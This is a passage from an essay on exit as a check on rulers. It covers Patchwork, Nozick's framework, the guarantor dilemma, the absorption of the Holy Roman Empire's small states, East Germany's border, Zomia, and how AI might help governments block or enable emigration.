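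Rulers have always depended on soldiers, who might turn on them or refuse to fire on the people. The lock directly guards against mutiny, and it makes captured weapons useless to residents who rebel. It cannot by itself make a soldier fire, but it makes refusal much less of a problem. A ruler who relies on a small, well-paid guard normally risks being overthrown by it. With locked weapons, the owners could keep such a guard safely, and weapons that needed no soldiers would remove the risk of refusal.

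Residents of a realm therefore have no vote, no prospect of a successful revolt and little hope that the army will change sides. Their main protection is that they can leave, but even this depends on the owners, because no higher authority can force a realm to let them go. Moldbug argues that a realm that trapped its residents would ruin its own business.

In the extraction-limit example, services cost 18 per resident, and a realm with close rivals can charge 22. Suppose a realm that barred residents from leaving could extract 40 from each, even after allowing for how badly trapped people work. The owners would gain 18 a year for every existing resident and lose a profit of 4 a year for every newcomer they scared away. They would profit overall unless they had expected more than four and a half newcomers for each existing resident. Fiercer competition makes the problem worse because it lowers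 the profit on each newcomer, and so the loss from scaring newcomers away.

Some residents would cost a realm more than they brought in. Moldbug asked what a realm should do with them and suggested, as a humane alternative to killing them, sealing them in cells connected to a permanent virtual reality. These residents could hardly count on exit, since other realms would have no commercial reason to admit them.

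The argument for peace between realms is much the same as Friedman's, that war is unprofitable, and it has the same weakness when one realm is far stronger than the others. The locked weapons add to the danger. Friedman's French president could not fight because his conscripts had left, but a realm that needed few soldiers could lose much of its population and still threaten its neighbours.

### Archipelago and the framework for utopia

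Scott Alexander has described Yarvin's early work as an inventive attempt to design an autocracy without the horrors of twentieth-century dictatorship. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out*, he argues that Yarvin later abandoned it for the kind of populist strongman it had warned against. Alexander's own design, "Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism" (2014), appears beside Yarvin's in Cave Complex's anthology *Patchwork, A Reader*. Archipelago differs from Yarvin's Patchwork chiefly in having a guarantor.

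Alexander imagines that a wizard reveals an unknown chain of islands and gives a ship to any group of like-minded people who want to found a community there. Each community may live by almost any rules it likes. A central body called UniGov uses an army, to which every community contributes, to stop them from invading each other. UniGov also deals with harms that cross borders, such as carbon emissions. Most importantly, it guards the right to leave, especially for children, who did not choose the community they were born into.

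Nozick had worked out the theory behind such a world forty years earlier, in the last part of *Anarchy, State and Utopia*. He asks the reader to imagine any world, on condition that everyone in it may leave for a world of their own imagining. He uses "association" for a world that all its inhabitants are free to leave, and "east-berlin" for one that some of them may not leave. Nobody could live off the others as an absolute monarch in an association, because they would all move to an otherwise identical world without the monarch. More generally, an association lasts only if no group of its members would do better on their own.

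Nozick then argues that each member would receive the full value of what they contribute, which would reduce the overcharge described earlier to zero. No association will give a newcomer more than it gains from having that person. If it offers less, another association can offer slightly more and still benefit. Since people can imagine as many associations as they like, the bidding continues until the offer equals the person's contribution.

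Exit is at its most powerful in this model, and Nozick listed how the real world differs from it. People cannot create ideal neighbours, so the number of communities is limited. Real communities affect each other and may fight, whereas in the model one association can harm another only by attracting its members. Moving costs money, and so does finding out what other places are like. Some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

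Nozick noticed a further problem inside the model. Suppose a community of *n* people produces *n*² in total and shares it equally. Ten people produce 100 and get 10 each, while a hundred people produce 10,000 and get 100 each. Everyone then has a reason to leave for a larger community, and communities will grow without limit. Nozick raised this as a technical difficulty in proving that stable communities exist, but it is also a case in which one community absorbs all the others without force. Tiebout excluded that case by giving every town a best size.

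Nozick thought that his framework, applied to the real world, would need a central authority to stop communities from seizing each other's people or property, settle disputes between them and enforce each person's right to leave. He admitted that this right would be complicated. A community may have paid for someone's education in return for a promise to work there, or may want to punish a crime before the offender leaves. Nozick also thought that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. By that reasoning, they could also sell their right to leave, and a community that everybody wanted to join could require newcomers to give it up.

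UniGov has a wider mandate than Nozick's authority because it also polices spillovers between communities. This helps residents who cannot escape pollution by moving, but it also gives UniGov a reason to intervene often, since most of what a community does affects somebody outside it. Even an authority with a narrower mandate may find it hard not to interfere. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* summarises an argument by the political theorist Chandran Kukathas that Nozick's state would have to decide how easy leaving should be and collect taxes, which could destroy communities that produce little surplus. Kukathas concluded that a state would "never be merely a framework", and preferred anarchy.

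Nozick wrote that he had "nothing special to add to the standard literature" on controlling the central authority through federations and checks and balances. Alexander begins his design by assuming a benevolent wizard.

### The guarantor dilemma

A guarantor must be strong enough to stop the strongest community from conquering its neighbours or locking its residents in. But it could then do the same things itself, and since it has power over every community, nobody can escape it by moving. *Re: Anarcho-Capitalism Stability*, a contribution to an online discussion of Friedman's ideas, describes a similar dilemma. Local powers that coordinate too little won't pay for a common defence, but if they solve this by refusing to do business with anyone who doesn't pay, they may have enough coordination to collude against their own residents.

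How bad the dilemma is depends on how strength is distributed. Let *S* be the strength of the strongest member, *R* the combined strength of the other members, and *G* the strength of the guarantor. Suppose that strength simply adds up, that the stronger side wins, and that everyone else unites against an aggressor. The guarantor and the other members can restrain the strongest member if *G* + *R* is greater than *S*. All the members together can restrain the guarantor if *S* + *R* is greater than *G*. Both are true when

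*S* − *R* < *G* < *S* + *R*

| Strongest member *S* | Other members combined *R* | Guarantor must be stronger than | Guarantor must be weaker than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | no minimum | 150 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 | 10,100 |

In the first row, the other members can restrain the strongest without a guarantor, which is roughly the situation Leeson and Stringham see among countries. In the second, they need a guarantor, and a wide range of strengths would make it strong enough without making it supreme. In the third, the guarantor's strength has to be within 1% of the dominant member's, and nobody could build or maintain such a balance on purpose. The dilemma is mild when strength is widely spread but becomes close to hopeless as one member pulls far ahead. Even this is optimistic, because the guarantor might side with the strongest member against the rest,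 as one would expect from Cowen's cartel.

One reply is to give the guarantor a very narrow mandate. In *Anarcho-Capitalism Stability* (1997), the economist Robin Hanson asked how small a state could be and still stabilise Friedman's competing legal systems. He suggested that the army needed for national defence might also enforce contracts between them, "sending in the army" against any that broke its word. In *Law as a Regulated Private Good* (2000), Hanson agreed with Friedman that outlaw firms would probably fail even if others did little to coordinate against them, but shared Cowen's concern about collusion. As a compromise, he proposed leaving law to private firms under antitrust regulation.

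A narrow mandate makes abuse easier to recognise, since a body whose only job is to stop invasions and keep borders open has no excuse for arresting its critics. It also makes being unable to leave the guarantor less harmful, because the guarantor does nothing except keep people free to leave everywhere else. But an army that can disband a rogue legal system can also ignore its own instructions, so the mandate protects people only if somebody can enforce it against that army.

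Dividing the guarantor's forces would help with that. If each community kept command of the troops it contributed to UniGov, it could withdraw them when UniGov overstepped, which would weaken the guarantor and strengthen the members at the same time. But a powerful community could also withdraw its troops when it was itself breaking the rules. The choice would matter more if the weapons were locked, because whoever held the codes would control the troops' ability to fight. Withdrawal would be almost meaningless if the codes were held centrally, whereas letting each community hold its own would make the division of power harder to undo.

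In *Subversive Innovation*, Borders considers the debate over whether Nozick's framework should be a monopoly, a coalition or a confederation largely a distraction, and would rather people started new communities, such as Próspera in Honduras. That may be good advice for founders, but for people whose community has a much stronger neighbour, which of the three guarantees the framework could determine whether they still have somewhere to go.

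The reply best supported by experience is that powerful guarantors already exist and often behave tolerably well. The American federal government could forcibly stop people from moving between states, but it doesn't. Friedman asked why the police and armed forces, who hold most of the weapons, don't run the country for their own benefit, and attributed this to "restraints interior to the men with guns". Voters add another restraint, since people who cannot leave a guarantor may still be able to remove its leaders. Both restraints depend on the guarantor needing people's cooperation, and a guarantor armed in the way Moldbug proposed would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

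## The small states of the Holy Roman Empire and their absorption

The Holy Roman Empire was a loose confederation in central Europe that lasted from the ninth century until 1806. Its members ranged from kingdoms and duchies to single towns and lands ruled by bishops. All were under an elected emperor, but by the early modern period each ruler decided how to govern and tax their own lands. *The Rise of Fiscal Capacity* (Cantoni, Mohr and Weigand, 2024) links 2,382 towns to their rulers for every year from 1400 to 1789 and identifies 636 distinct territories over the whole period. In the late eighteenth century about 300 existed at one time, or closer to 1,800 counting the tiny estates of the imperial knights, whose only lord was the emperor.

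For centuries these small states survived beside France, the Habsburg lands and later Prussia, any of which could have overrun most of them. The Empire was a much weaker guarantor than Scott Alexander's UniGov because it had no standing army and relied on its members for troops and taxes.

### Leaving over religion

In 1555, after years of conflict between Catholic and Lutheran princes, the Peace of Augsburg let most rulers choose one of the two faiths for their territory. Subjects who disagreed could conform or use their legal right to emigrate under Article 24, which is translated in German History Intersections' *Ius emigrandi of the Religious Peace of Augsburg (1555)*. Families could sell their possessions and settle elsewhere after paying any taxes they owed and "a reasonable sum" for release from servile obligations.

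The payment made leaving more expensive, so a ruler could take more from those who stayed. If it cost a family 100, that would be equivalent to 5 a year at 5% interest, and the ruler could take up to 5 more each year without making it worthwhile for them to leave. Until the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, serfs still needed their lord's permission to leave, so the people with the heaviest obligations had the weakest right to go. The treaty also extended the settlement to Calvinists, and it remained the basis of religious coexistence until 1803, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*. Article 24 did not oblige any ruler to take the emigrants in.

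The princes were not trying to compete for subjects when they granted this right. A Lutheran ruler might be glad to see Catholics go, and they might not want to go at all. The preceding article of *The Religious Peace of Augsburg, 1555* forbade rulers to convert each other's subjects or protect them against their own magistrates. This resembles an agreement between firms not to poach each other's customers. In *Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System*, Acharya and Lee (2018) model territorial states in general as a cartel whose rulers keep taxes high by limiting competition in the "market for governance". The Augsburg article fits their model, although the princes were probably more worried about another religious war than about their revenue.

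### Competing for skilled refugees

Rulers competed for settlers when their lands were short of people. The Thirty Years' War (1618–48) and plague had emptied much of Brandenburg, one of the Empire's larger members. In October 1685, Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France, and three weeks later the ruler of Brandenburg, Frederick William, invited French Protestants, or Huguenots, to settle in his lands. His Edict of Potsdam offered them free use of abandoned houses and land, loans to start businesses, and a 15-year exemption from every tax except the one on consumption. They could also ignore guild rules for 10 years, later extended to 15. Musée protestant's *The Huguenot Refuge* recounts that Frederick William's agents had copies of the edict smuggled into France.

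About 200,000 Huguenots fled France, although the penalties for leaving included life imprisonment and death. *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology* (Hornung 2014) reports that 16,000 to 20,000 of them went to Brandenburg-Prussia, a country of about 1.5 million. The rich mostly preferred England and the Netherlands. So people could escape even the strongest ruler in western Europe, and a weaker ruler had reason to offer them good terms.

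But these terms were for skilled newcomers, and from February 1686 Frederick William refused entry to unskilled Huguenots. The edict promised refugees a free choice of town, but officials steered many of them to the places that had lost the most people. The natives went on paying their taxes, though they did learn trades from the Huguenots. Hornung found that textile works in towns with a larger share of Huguenots in 1700 were more productive a century later. These benefits came from immigration and are little evidence that exit made rulers treat their existing subjects any better.

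Some evidence suggests that rulers were treating their subjects worse. Bosshart and Weigand (2025), in *Crisis, State Capacity, and the Rise of Autocracy*, argue that the Thirty Years' War led to stronger autocracies in Germany. Rulers took on more power to organise supplies and prevent plunder, then used it after the war for propaganda and repression. The war made rulers want settlers, but it also helped them dismantle the parliaments that gave their subjects a voice.

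### Small states in an age of cannon

Historians have often argued that artillery, expensive fortresses and large armies gave big states a decisive advantage from about 1500. Abramson (2017), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, tested this by mapping every European state from 1100 to 1790. To count as a state, a territory had to be able to tax, have its own executive and be free of foreign occupation.

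The median size of a state fell from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to about 300 in 1790. Larger states were also less likely to survive. Among states that had already lasted a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. The new weapons did not measurably change this pattern.

Abramson attributes the result to rulers' ability to hire soldiers, which let a rich town field as many as a kingdom. Genoa raised 40,000 men in 1295, while the French army at the end of the Hundred Years' War had about 14,000. Small states were most common where towns were growing. Small states might also have encouraged towns to grow, so he used changes in how well the local climate suited wheat to isolate the effect of towns. Doubling the urban population of a 10,000-square-kilometre area added between 0.4 and 0.9 of a state.

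Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, combined Abramson's border data with a list of 346 wars and reached a less reassuring conclusion. The number of states fell only from 263 in 1490 to 215 in 1790, but the chance that two random points in Europe belonged to the same state rose from 9% to 23%. Small states disappeared more often than large ones in wartime, while large states disappeared more often in peacetime, sometimes through dynastic unions.

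The two sets of findings are compatible. If one state held half of a continent's land and a hundred others held half a percent each, the typical state would be tiny, but two points chosen at random would have the same ruler about 25% of the time. Someone looking for a new home would have a hundred small states to choose from, but all of them would be in danger if the large one attacked. Europe in 1790 still had many independent jurisdictions, but a few had become much more dangerous to the rest.

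### Why leagues of towns lost

Small states could pool their strength. In 1385, the Swabian League of southern German towns raised more than 12,000 infantry. Three years later, a smaller force of lords beat the league at Döffingen, partly because the league's army needed the consent of some forty commissioners to manoeuvre.

Spruyt (1994) argues in *Institutional Selection in International Relations* that this kind of weakness explains why territorial states had displaced the leagues by about 1650. His main example is the Hanseatic League, an association of 160 to 200 trading towns that dominated northern commerce. Its members never agreed on a currency, a legal code or a set of weights and measures, because each town could gain by keeping its own. They also left the fighting to one another, and the Saxon members were slow to help when some of the towns went to war with Denmark.

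Foreign rulers found the Hansa hard to deal with. It negotiated treaties as a body, but each town could decide whether to ratify them. In the sixteenth century, English negotiators asked which towns belonged, to learn which ships could claim the Hansa's privileges. The Hansa refused to tell them, fearing that England would make deals with individual towns. A king could commit all his subjects to a treaty and punish those who broke it. Spruyt argues that other rulers therefore preferred to deal with kings, and that people and towns either joined territorial states or copied them.

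In *Emergence of a New Hanseatic League* (2018), Frazier, an advocate of special economic zones, puts more of the blame for the Hansa's decline on its treatment of outsiders. The league was still strong enough to defeat England in a naval war that ended in 1474. But its towns kept foreign merchants out, and traders and investors went to Amsterdam and Antwerp, which welcomed them. In this account, the Hansa lost them to competitors much as a badly run town loses residents in Tiebout's theory. Both explanations are plausible, and neither requires conquest.

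The leagues' members did not lose their independence as soon as the leagues declined. Lübeck, Hamburg and Bremen outlived the Hansa as free cities. But small states had lost one means of defending themselves and depended more on the Empire and on rivalries between their neighbours.

### Courts, buffers and the balance of power

Subjects of the Empire's states could sue their own rulers in its two supreme courts, the Imperial Chamber Court and the Aulic Council. When the nobles of Mecklenburg complained about their duke, the emperor authorised Hanover and Brunswick to send in troops, which they did in 1719. The Aulic Council suspended the duke in 1728. Hanover then held several Mecklenburg districts for decades as security for its expenses. The courts had no troops of their own, so they needed a strong neighbouring state willing to enforce their rulings.

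This didn't work against the strongest members. After Frederick the Great of Prussia invaded Saxony in 1756, the Empire sent an army against him alongside the French, and he routed both at Rossbach the following year.

Rival great powers did more to restrain each other. In 1778 Austria tried to take part of Bavaria, and Prussia went to war to stop it. In 1785 the emperor, Joseph II, tried to exchange the Austrian Netherlands for Bavaria, and Frederick II of Prussia organised a league of princes to oppose him. Frederick preferred an independent Bavaria to a larger Austria. He had no principled objection to taking land, and had seized the rich province of Silesia from Austria in 1740.

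This kind of balance of power can substitute for a guarantor without the guarantor dilemma, because nobody has to command a force stronger than everyone else's. But it protects states, and only indirectly the people in them. Prussia, for example, did not go to war to keep Bavaria's borders open to emigrants. People in the small states could also suffer badly from other countries' wars, which they could do little to prevent. During the Thirty Years' War, as Cederman and colleagues note, Sweden took so much from occupied parts of Germany that it hardly needed to raise taxes at home.

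### The division of 1803

The balance failed during the wars that followed the French Revolution. France occupied the German lands west of the Rhine, and Prussia made peace in 1795. The next year, Prussia accepted a French promise of church land east of the river as compensation for its losses. Austria struck a similar bargain in 1797, then went back to war and lost again. The Treaty of Lunéville in 1801 confirmed the French annexation and entitled hereditary princes who had lost land to France to compensation inside the Empire, which other members of the Empire had to provide.

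A committee of the Empire's assembly announced the settlement in February 1803, following a plan that France and Russia had drawn up. It abolished 112 of the Empire's members, including nearly all the church states and 45 of the 51 free cities. More than three million people got a new ruler without moving. Prussia had lost land with about 140,000 inhabitants and received land with about 600,000 as compensation. Baden gave up about 30,000 people and gained about 240,000.

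Bavaria, Baden and Württemberg fought on Napoleon's side in 1805, when he defeated Austria and Russia at Austerlitz. In 1806 sixteen princes left the Empire to form the Confederation of the Rhine under his protection, and the more powerful of them took over dozens of small principalities and the knights' estates. That August Francis II, the last Holy Roman Emperor, gave up the title.

Power had been very unequal for centuries without this happening. What had changed was the choice facing the larger states. Let *r* be the harm a state expects from its rivals' growth if a division goes ahead, *q* the chance that resisting would stop the division, and *g* the value of the land it would get by joining in. Let *c* be the cost of fighting and *L* what it would lose if it fought and failed. Resisting is better than joining if

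*qr* > *g* + *c* + (1 − *q*)*L*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *r* is 100, *c* is 10 and *L* is 20.

| Chance of stopping the division *q* | Land on offer *g* | Left side | Right side | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 80 | 14 | Resist |
| 0.3 | 0 | 30 | 24 | Resist |
| 0.8 | 50 | 80 | 64 | Resist |
| 0.3 | 50 | 30 | 74 | Join |

French victories lowered *q*, and the bishops' and cities' lands raised *g*. In this example, joining is worthwhile only when both change, though with other numbers either change could be enough. Among the real states, Austria fought France repeatedly before 1806, while Baden had much less chance of stopping anyone and gained a great deal by joining.

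Rivalry between neighbours protects a buffer state only until they agree on how to divide it, and they could do this without France. Austria, Prussia and Russia had each wanted to keep the others from dominating Poland, and they resolved this in 1772 by each taking part of its territory.

### Were the small states already failing?

The small states may instead have been badly run relics whose end Napoleon only hastened. Cantoni and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. From the sixteenth century, some German rulers set up Chambers, permanent offices of trained officials who kept central accounts of the ruler's income. Territories with a Chamber were more likely to survive and grow. They built more fortifications and lost fewer towns to attack, and their rulers' daughters married more powerful princes. Only 39 territories ever set up a Chamber, so most of the Empire's members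 were falling behind long before the French arrived.

Legal status and connections, however, seem to have mattered more than good administration in determining which states survived. The well-administered states of Münster, Trier and Paderborn all had Chambers, but they disappeared by 1803 because bishops ruled them. Reuss-Greiz and Schaumburg-Lippe were tiny and did not set up Chambers until the eighteenth century, yet they survived into the twentieth. Liechtenstein had only a few thousand inhabitants in 1806 and is still independent. The count of the Leyen kept his small territory in 1806 because his uncle was an ally of Napoleon.

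The speed of the collapse is also evidence against slow decay as the explanation. In the data Cederman and colleagues used, all of Europe had a net loss of 48 states in three hundred years, while the settlement of 1803 abolished more than twice as many members of the Empire at once. The opposing view has some merit, though, because the small states were failing as a system of defence, even where they still governed adequately. Most had long been unable to defend themselves without outside help, and the gradual growth of Prussia and Austria had left fewer powers to provide it.

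### What came back in 1815

A coalition eventually defeated Napoleon, but it did not restore the small states. Bavaria had changed sides in 1813 after Austria guaranteed its sovereignty and promised compensation for any land it gave back. The victors needed the larger German states, and those states wanted to keep most of what they had taken. The German Confederation, which replaced the Empire in 1815, had 39 members by 1817, of which only four were free cities: Hamburg, Bremen, Lübeck and Frankfurt.

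The Confederation's founding act gave Germans a better right to leave than the Peace of Augsburg had. They could move for any reason to any member state that would accept them, and take their property without paying a departure tax. Most people may not have been worse off than before, since 39 states still offered a fair choice, and Bavaria and Baden adopted constitutions with elected chambers in 1818. But the number of separately ruled states Germans could choose from had fallen by more than four-fifths, and the people of the abolished states had no say in the change.

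## How states closed off escape in East Germany and upland Southeast Asia

Napoleon's German allies had reduced the number of states people could move to. East Germany, which made emigration illegal in 1952, instead blocked the way to states that still existed. According to one influential account, the states of Southeast Asia ended escape by extending their rule into the hills where people had taken refuge. In terms of the extraction limit, the Berlin Wall raised the moving cost, and the roads into the hills lowered the outside option.

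### The open border in Berlin

About 2.7 million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and August 1961, according to German History in Documents and Images. The country had about 17 million inhabitants at the end of that period. Many who left were young. *The Age Distribution of Refugees from the Soviet Occupation Zone*, from the same source, shows that 49% of the 207,000 refugees in 1961 were under 25 and only 7% were 65 or older.

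West Germany automatically treated these emigrants as citizens, so they had no trouble getting in, and they kept their language. Getting out became harder after 1952, when East Germany began to fortify its long border with West Germany, but people could still cross from East to West Berlin. Time's *The Bone in Russia's Throat* described how anyone could take a city train to the western sectors, where airliners waited to fly refugees on to West Germany.

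In August 1961 the East German government closed this route with the Berlin Wall. Although West Germany remained as attractive and welcoming as before, the number of refugees fell by nine-tenths, to 21,000 in 1962, and the share aged 65 or over rose to 26%.

### Deciding who may leave

A small legal way out remained through exit visas, and the authorities used the applications to screen people who wanted to leave. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* (Michel, Miller and Peters, 2023) analyses more than 20,000 pages of these applications from the state archives and finds that pensioners were more likely to get permission and professionals less likely. Active opponents also had a better chance of getting out, though the authorities punished them for applying.

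*A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (Lueders 2025) describes how East Germany handled applications to leave. Officials normally rejected a first application to see how determined the applicant was, and applicants and their relatives could lose jobs or university places. Many applicants responded by making a nuisance of themselves. They quit work, stayed away from elections, tied white ribbons to their car aerials or repeatedly broke the law. The Stasi, the secret police, watched public life and known dissidents closely but had trouble identifying people who kept their discontent private. The visa system helped the Stasi by getting those people to identify themselves.

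East Germany loosened its emigration rules in late 1983 because of outside pressure. It was close to bankruptcy, and West Germany offered two loans of a billion marks each, on conditions that included easier emigration. The Soviet Union, which wanted an arms agreement with the West, also pressed for looser rules. First-time applications to leave rose from about 10,300 a year to 57,600 in 1984, and over two years about 65,200 more people left than would have at the earlier rate.

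Lueders compared changes in crime between counties that lost many people and counties that lost few. At first, crime fell more where more people had left, as the authorities had hoped. A few years later, attempts to cross the border illegally had risen in those counties. People there had seen their neighbours defy the state and leave, and they now had more friends and relatives to join in the West. The government chose whom to release, so the comparison is not a clean experiment, but the later rise is hard to explain as something the government wanted.

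### Why a closed border needs a secret police

*Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (Hirschman, 1993) revisits the relationship between exit and voice because the two together brought down the East German regime in 1989. Hirschman had mostly treated them as alternatives, and East Germany had long seemed to fit that view.

If leaving reduces protest, a wall should increase it. *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006) shows why. In an example with invented numbers, a government and its citizens have 100 to divide. If the citizens left, they would have 40 and the government would have 20. The government offers unorganised citizens 40, just enough to keep them. Organised citizens can also bargain for half of the 40 that would be lost if they left, which brings their total to 60. Organising is therefore worth 20 to them.

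More generally, let *e* be what the citizens would have after leaving, *g* what the government would have without them, and *w* the cost of organising, including the risk of prison. Citizens organise if

*w* < (100 − *e* − *g*) / 2

A wall lowers *e*. In the table it falls from 40 to 10, while *g* stays at 20.

| Border | Cost of organising | Gain from organising | Do citizens organise? | Government's share |
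|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 25 | 20 | No | 60 |
| Closed | 25 | 35 | Yes | 55 |
| Closed, with more repression | 40 | 35 | No | 90 |

Only closing the border leaves this government slightly worse off, because its citizens now have more to gain by resisting. If the government also makes protest more dangerous, its share rises by half. Gehlbach concluded that leaders whose interests conflict with their citizens' always want to suppress voice but may or may not want to restrict exit. East Germany's rulers did both. Soviet troops had crushed strikes and demonstrations in June 1953, and few people doubted that they would do it again.

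### How the two worked together in 1989

The arrangement depended on other governments, and in 1989 they stopped cooperating. The Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev no longer promised to rescue its allies by force. In May, Hungary began to dismantle the barriers on its border with Austria, and on 11 September it let East Germans through. Bleiker (1993) reports in *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* that 15,000 reached the West within three days.

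In Gehlbach's model, easier exit by itself makes protest less likely. But the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig grew from 25,000 people on 2 October to 70,000 a week later and 120,000 the week after that. Some demonstrators shouted that they wanted to get out, and others that they were staying. Hirschman thought the government's failure to stop the flight had revealed a general decline in its authority. Gehlbach adds that the flight may also have shown people how unhappy their neighbours were. The protests may also have grown because they had become less dangerous, since Soviet tanks were no longer likely to come.

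The departures also left hospitals, factories and public transport short of staff, and soldiers had to fill in. On 12 October, the party leadership declared that "socialism needs everybody". On 9 November, the government announced that its citizens could travel freely, and crowds climbed the Wall that night while the guards looked on.

Pfaff argues in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* that mass departures can give discontented people a focal point for protest, whereas most theories treat emigration as an easier substitute for it. This effect seems to have a limit, because protests need people who stay. Earlier work by Pfaff and Kim, cited by Gehlbach, found that protest and emigration rose together in places where few people had left, but that beyond a certain level more emigration went with less protest.

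East Germany lost control of its people partly because, despite its strong police force, it was a weak state that depended on its own workers, West German credit, Soviet troops and Hungarian border guards. A power that dominated its neighbours would not have had to worry about people escaping through another country.

### Refuge in the hills

*The Art of Not Being Governed* (Scott, 2009) examines a much older kind of exit. The political scientist James C. Scott uses the name Zomia for the uplands that stretch from central Vietnam to north-eastern India, an area of 2.5 million square kilometres with about 100 million inhabitants. He argues that these people are runaways, though lowlanders have tended to see them as survivors from an earlier stage of history. Over two thousand years, he says, people fled to the hills to escape slavery, conscription, taxes, forced labour, epidemics and wars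 in the valley kingdoms.

James C. Scott interprets much of hill life as a way to avoid being governed. Hill people lived scattered over rough ground, moved often and grew crops that suited this mobility. More controversially, he suggests that they relied on speech instead of writing for the same reason. The "friction of terrain" protected them. Mountains made it slow and expensive for a premodern state to send soldiers and tax collectors, so its power weakened at higher elevations.

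Scott insists that this analysis makes little sense after the Second World War. Railways, all-weather roads, telephones, aircraft and helicopters, and more recently information technology, let governments reach places they had never been able to rule. They wanted secure borders and the hills' natural resources, and they settled loyal lowland farmers in the hills. Villagers could still walk uphill, but they would be under the same government there, so states did not need a wall to keep them from escaping.

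Even in Scott's account, escape did little to improve the valley kingdoms. Their rulers needed people to farm and fight, so they had a lot to lose when subjects ran away. Scott describes them responding with slave raids and military campaigns, which is closer to how East Germany reacted than to how a town would react in Tiebout's theory.

### Were the hill peoples runaways?

Several specialists doubt Scott's account. The historian Victor Lieberman set out his objections in *A zone of refuge in Southeast Asia?* (2010), and Understanding Society's *Zomia reconsidered* (2010) summarises them. Lieberman blamed Scott's factual errors on his limited use of Burmese-language sources. For example, Scott put literacy in Southeast Asia below 1%, while Lieberman documented 50% for Burma in 1800. More damagingly, Lieberman found only a limited record of people fleeing from the valleys to the hills, except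 perhaps in central Vietnam. He also thought sea trade mattered as much as manpower to a kingdom's military success. If so, rulers had less to lose from runaways than Scott supposed.

Borneo is the most difficult case for Scott's argument. Its highlanders also practised shifting cultivation and spoke many local languages, but no predatory lowland state surrounded them. These traits can evidently develop among people who are not fleeing anyone.

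Sadan (2010), a historian who reviewed the book, complained that Scott worked almost entirely from secondary sources in English and never properly defined "the state". Sadan had spent years studying Jinghpaw, a language of northern Burma, and saw no evidence that its speakers once had writing and gave it up. Some of their chiefs could read and write Assamese or Burmese when colonial officials first met them. Sadan accepted that people fled to the hills but did not accept that flight made hill societies what they were.

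These are strong objections to the idea that the hills protected large numbers of lowlanders from bad rulers. They matter less for Scott's account of how the hills lost their independence, because a village that had always been beyond the state's reach lost as much when the road arrived as one founded by fugitives. But 1945 is probably too exact a date for the change. Sadan points out that war and globalisation were already disrupting the pattern before then, and Scott allows that the change came earlier in some places.

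### What AI could add

Governments closed both kinds of exit without AI, and many still restrict departures by ordinary means. Lueders cites data showing that 79% of today's autocracies impose some limits on foreign travel, compared with 4% of democracies. Michel and colleagues recount that China jailed the artist Ai Weiwei in 2011 and took his passport, returning it only in 2015. Confiscating a passport costs far less than building a wall, and it lets everyone else keep travelling.

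How much AI will add to this is uncertain, but East Germany's difficulties suggest where it would help a government most. The Stasi could not tell which quiet citizens were thinking of leaving. Software that analysed messages, payments and movements might identify many of them before they applied to leave. The government could then stop engineers from leaving while still letting pensioners go.

An automated system that refused passports without giving reasons might avoid the rise in illegal crossings that followed the 1983 reform. East Germans learned from their neighbours that defiance could earn a visa, but people would learn much less from their neighbours' unexplained refusals. Automated gates would also replace guards like those who hesitated in front of the crowd in November 1989, although somebody would still have to decide to keep the gates shut.

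People who had already left might not be safe either. East German officials punished the relatives of people who applied to leave, and a government can threaten an emigrant's family at home in the same way. The threat works only if the government knows what the emigrant is doing. AI could make it easy to follow thousands of emigrants' public statements in any language, and leaving would then give them less freedom than it does now.

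The same surveillance would make it riskier to organise a protest, so it could put a government directly in the last row of Gehlbach's table, where citizens can neither leave nor bargain. Some people would still escape, because all these systems would make mistakes and officials would no doubt sell exemptions.

### Cheaper moves for those who can go

AI also lowers the moving cost. Machine translation makes it easier to live among people who speak another language. An AI assistant can explain visa rules, help with forms and compare taxes and schools, which brings people closer to the well-informed residents Tiebout assumed. Those who can work remotely may be able to keep their jobs when they move, much like his residents living on dividends. (If AI takes over the jobs themselves, their former holders will have less to offer a new country.)

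The two effects can be compared by adding the risk of failure to the extraction limit. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt to leave succeeds, and *F* the punishment if it fails. Someone who fails remains under the same government and suffers the punishment too. The most the government can take becomes

*t* ≤ *b* − *u* + *m* + *F*(1 − *s*)/*s*

The table uses the earlier figures, with services worth 30 and an outside option of 12, and sets the punishment at 10.

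| Chance of getting out | Most the government can charge if moving costs 4 | Most it can charge if moving is free |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22 | 18 |
| 90% | 23.1 | 19.1 |
| 50% | 32 | 28 |
| 10% | 112 | 108 |

Help with moving can lower the limit by at most 4, because the moving cost cannot fall below zero. Better detection can raise the limit indefinitely, and when the chance of a successful escape is 10%, the limit is probably more than the resident owns. So when a government wants to keep people in and has much better systems than they do, its advantage in detection should easily outweigh the help they get with moving.

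Wide access to AI changes this most where the government already lets people go. The first row applies there, and cheaper moves lower the most the government can take, from 22 towards 18. In a closed country, residents with good AI of their own might find gaps in the border or communicate without being watched, improving their chance of getting out. But they would still face physical barriers that AI can't remove, so the benefit is less certain for the people who need it most.

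Emigrants also need somewhere to go. Few can claim citizenship in another country, as East Germans could in West Germany, and the countries they apply to can use AI to screen and reject them. If AI helps every applicant write a good application, officials may start to ask for things that AI cannot supply, such as money or family connections.

Maize, an older technology that spread to everyone, had mixed results for the highlanders of Zomia. In *Zomia and beyond*, Michaud (2010) describes how it arrived from America in the sixteenth century and grew well on poor, steep land, which helped highlanders establish themselves there. It also allowed Han Chinese farmers from the crowded lowlands to follow them into the hills, and the highlanders came into conflict with the imperial administration as they tried to hold their ground.

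## Próspera and other new jurisdictions inside existing states

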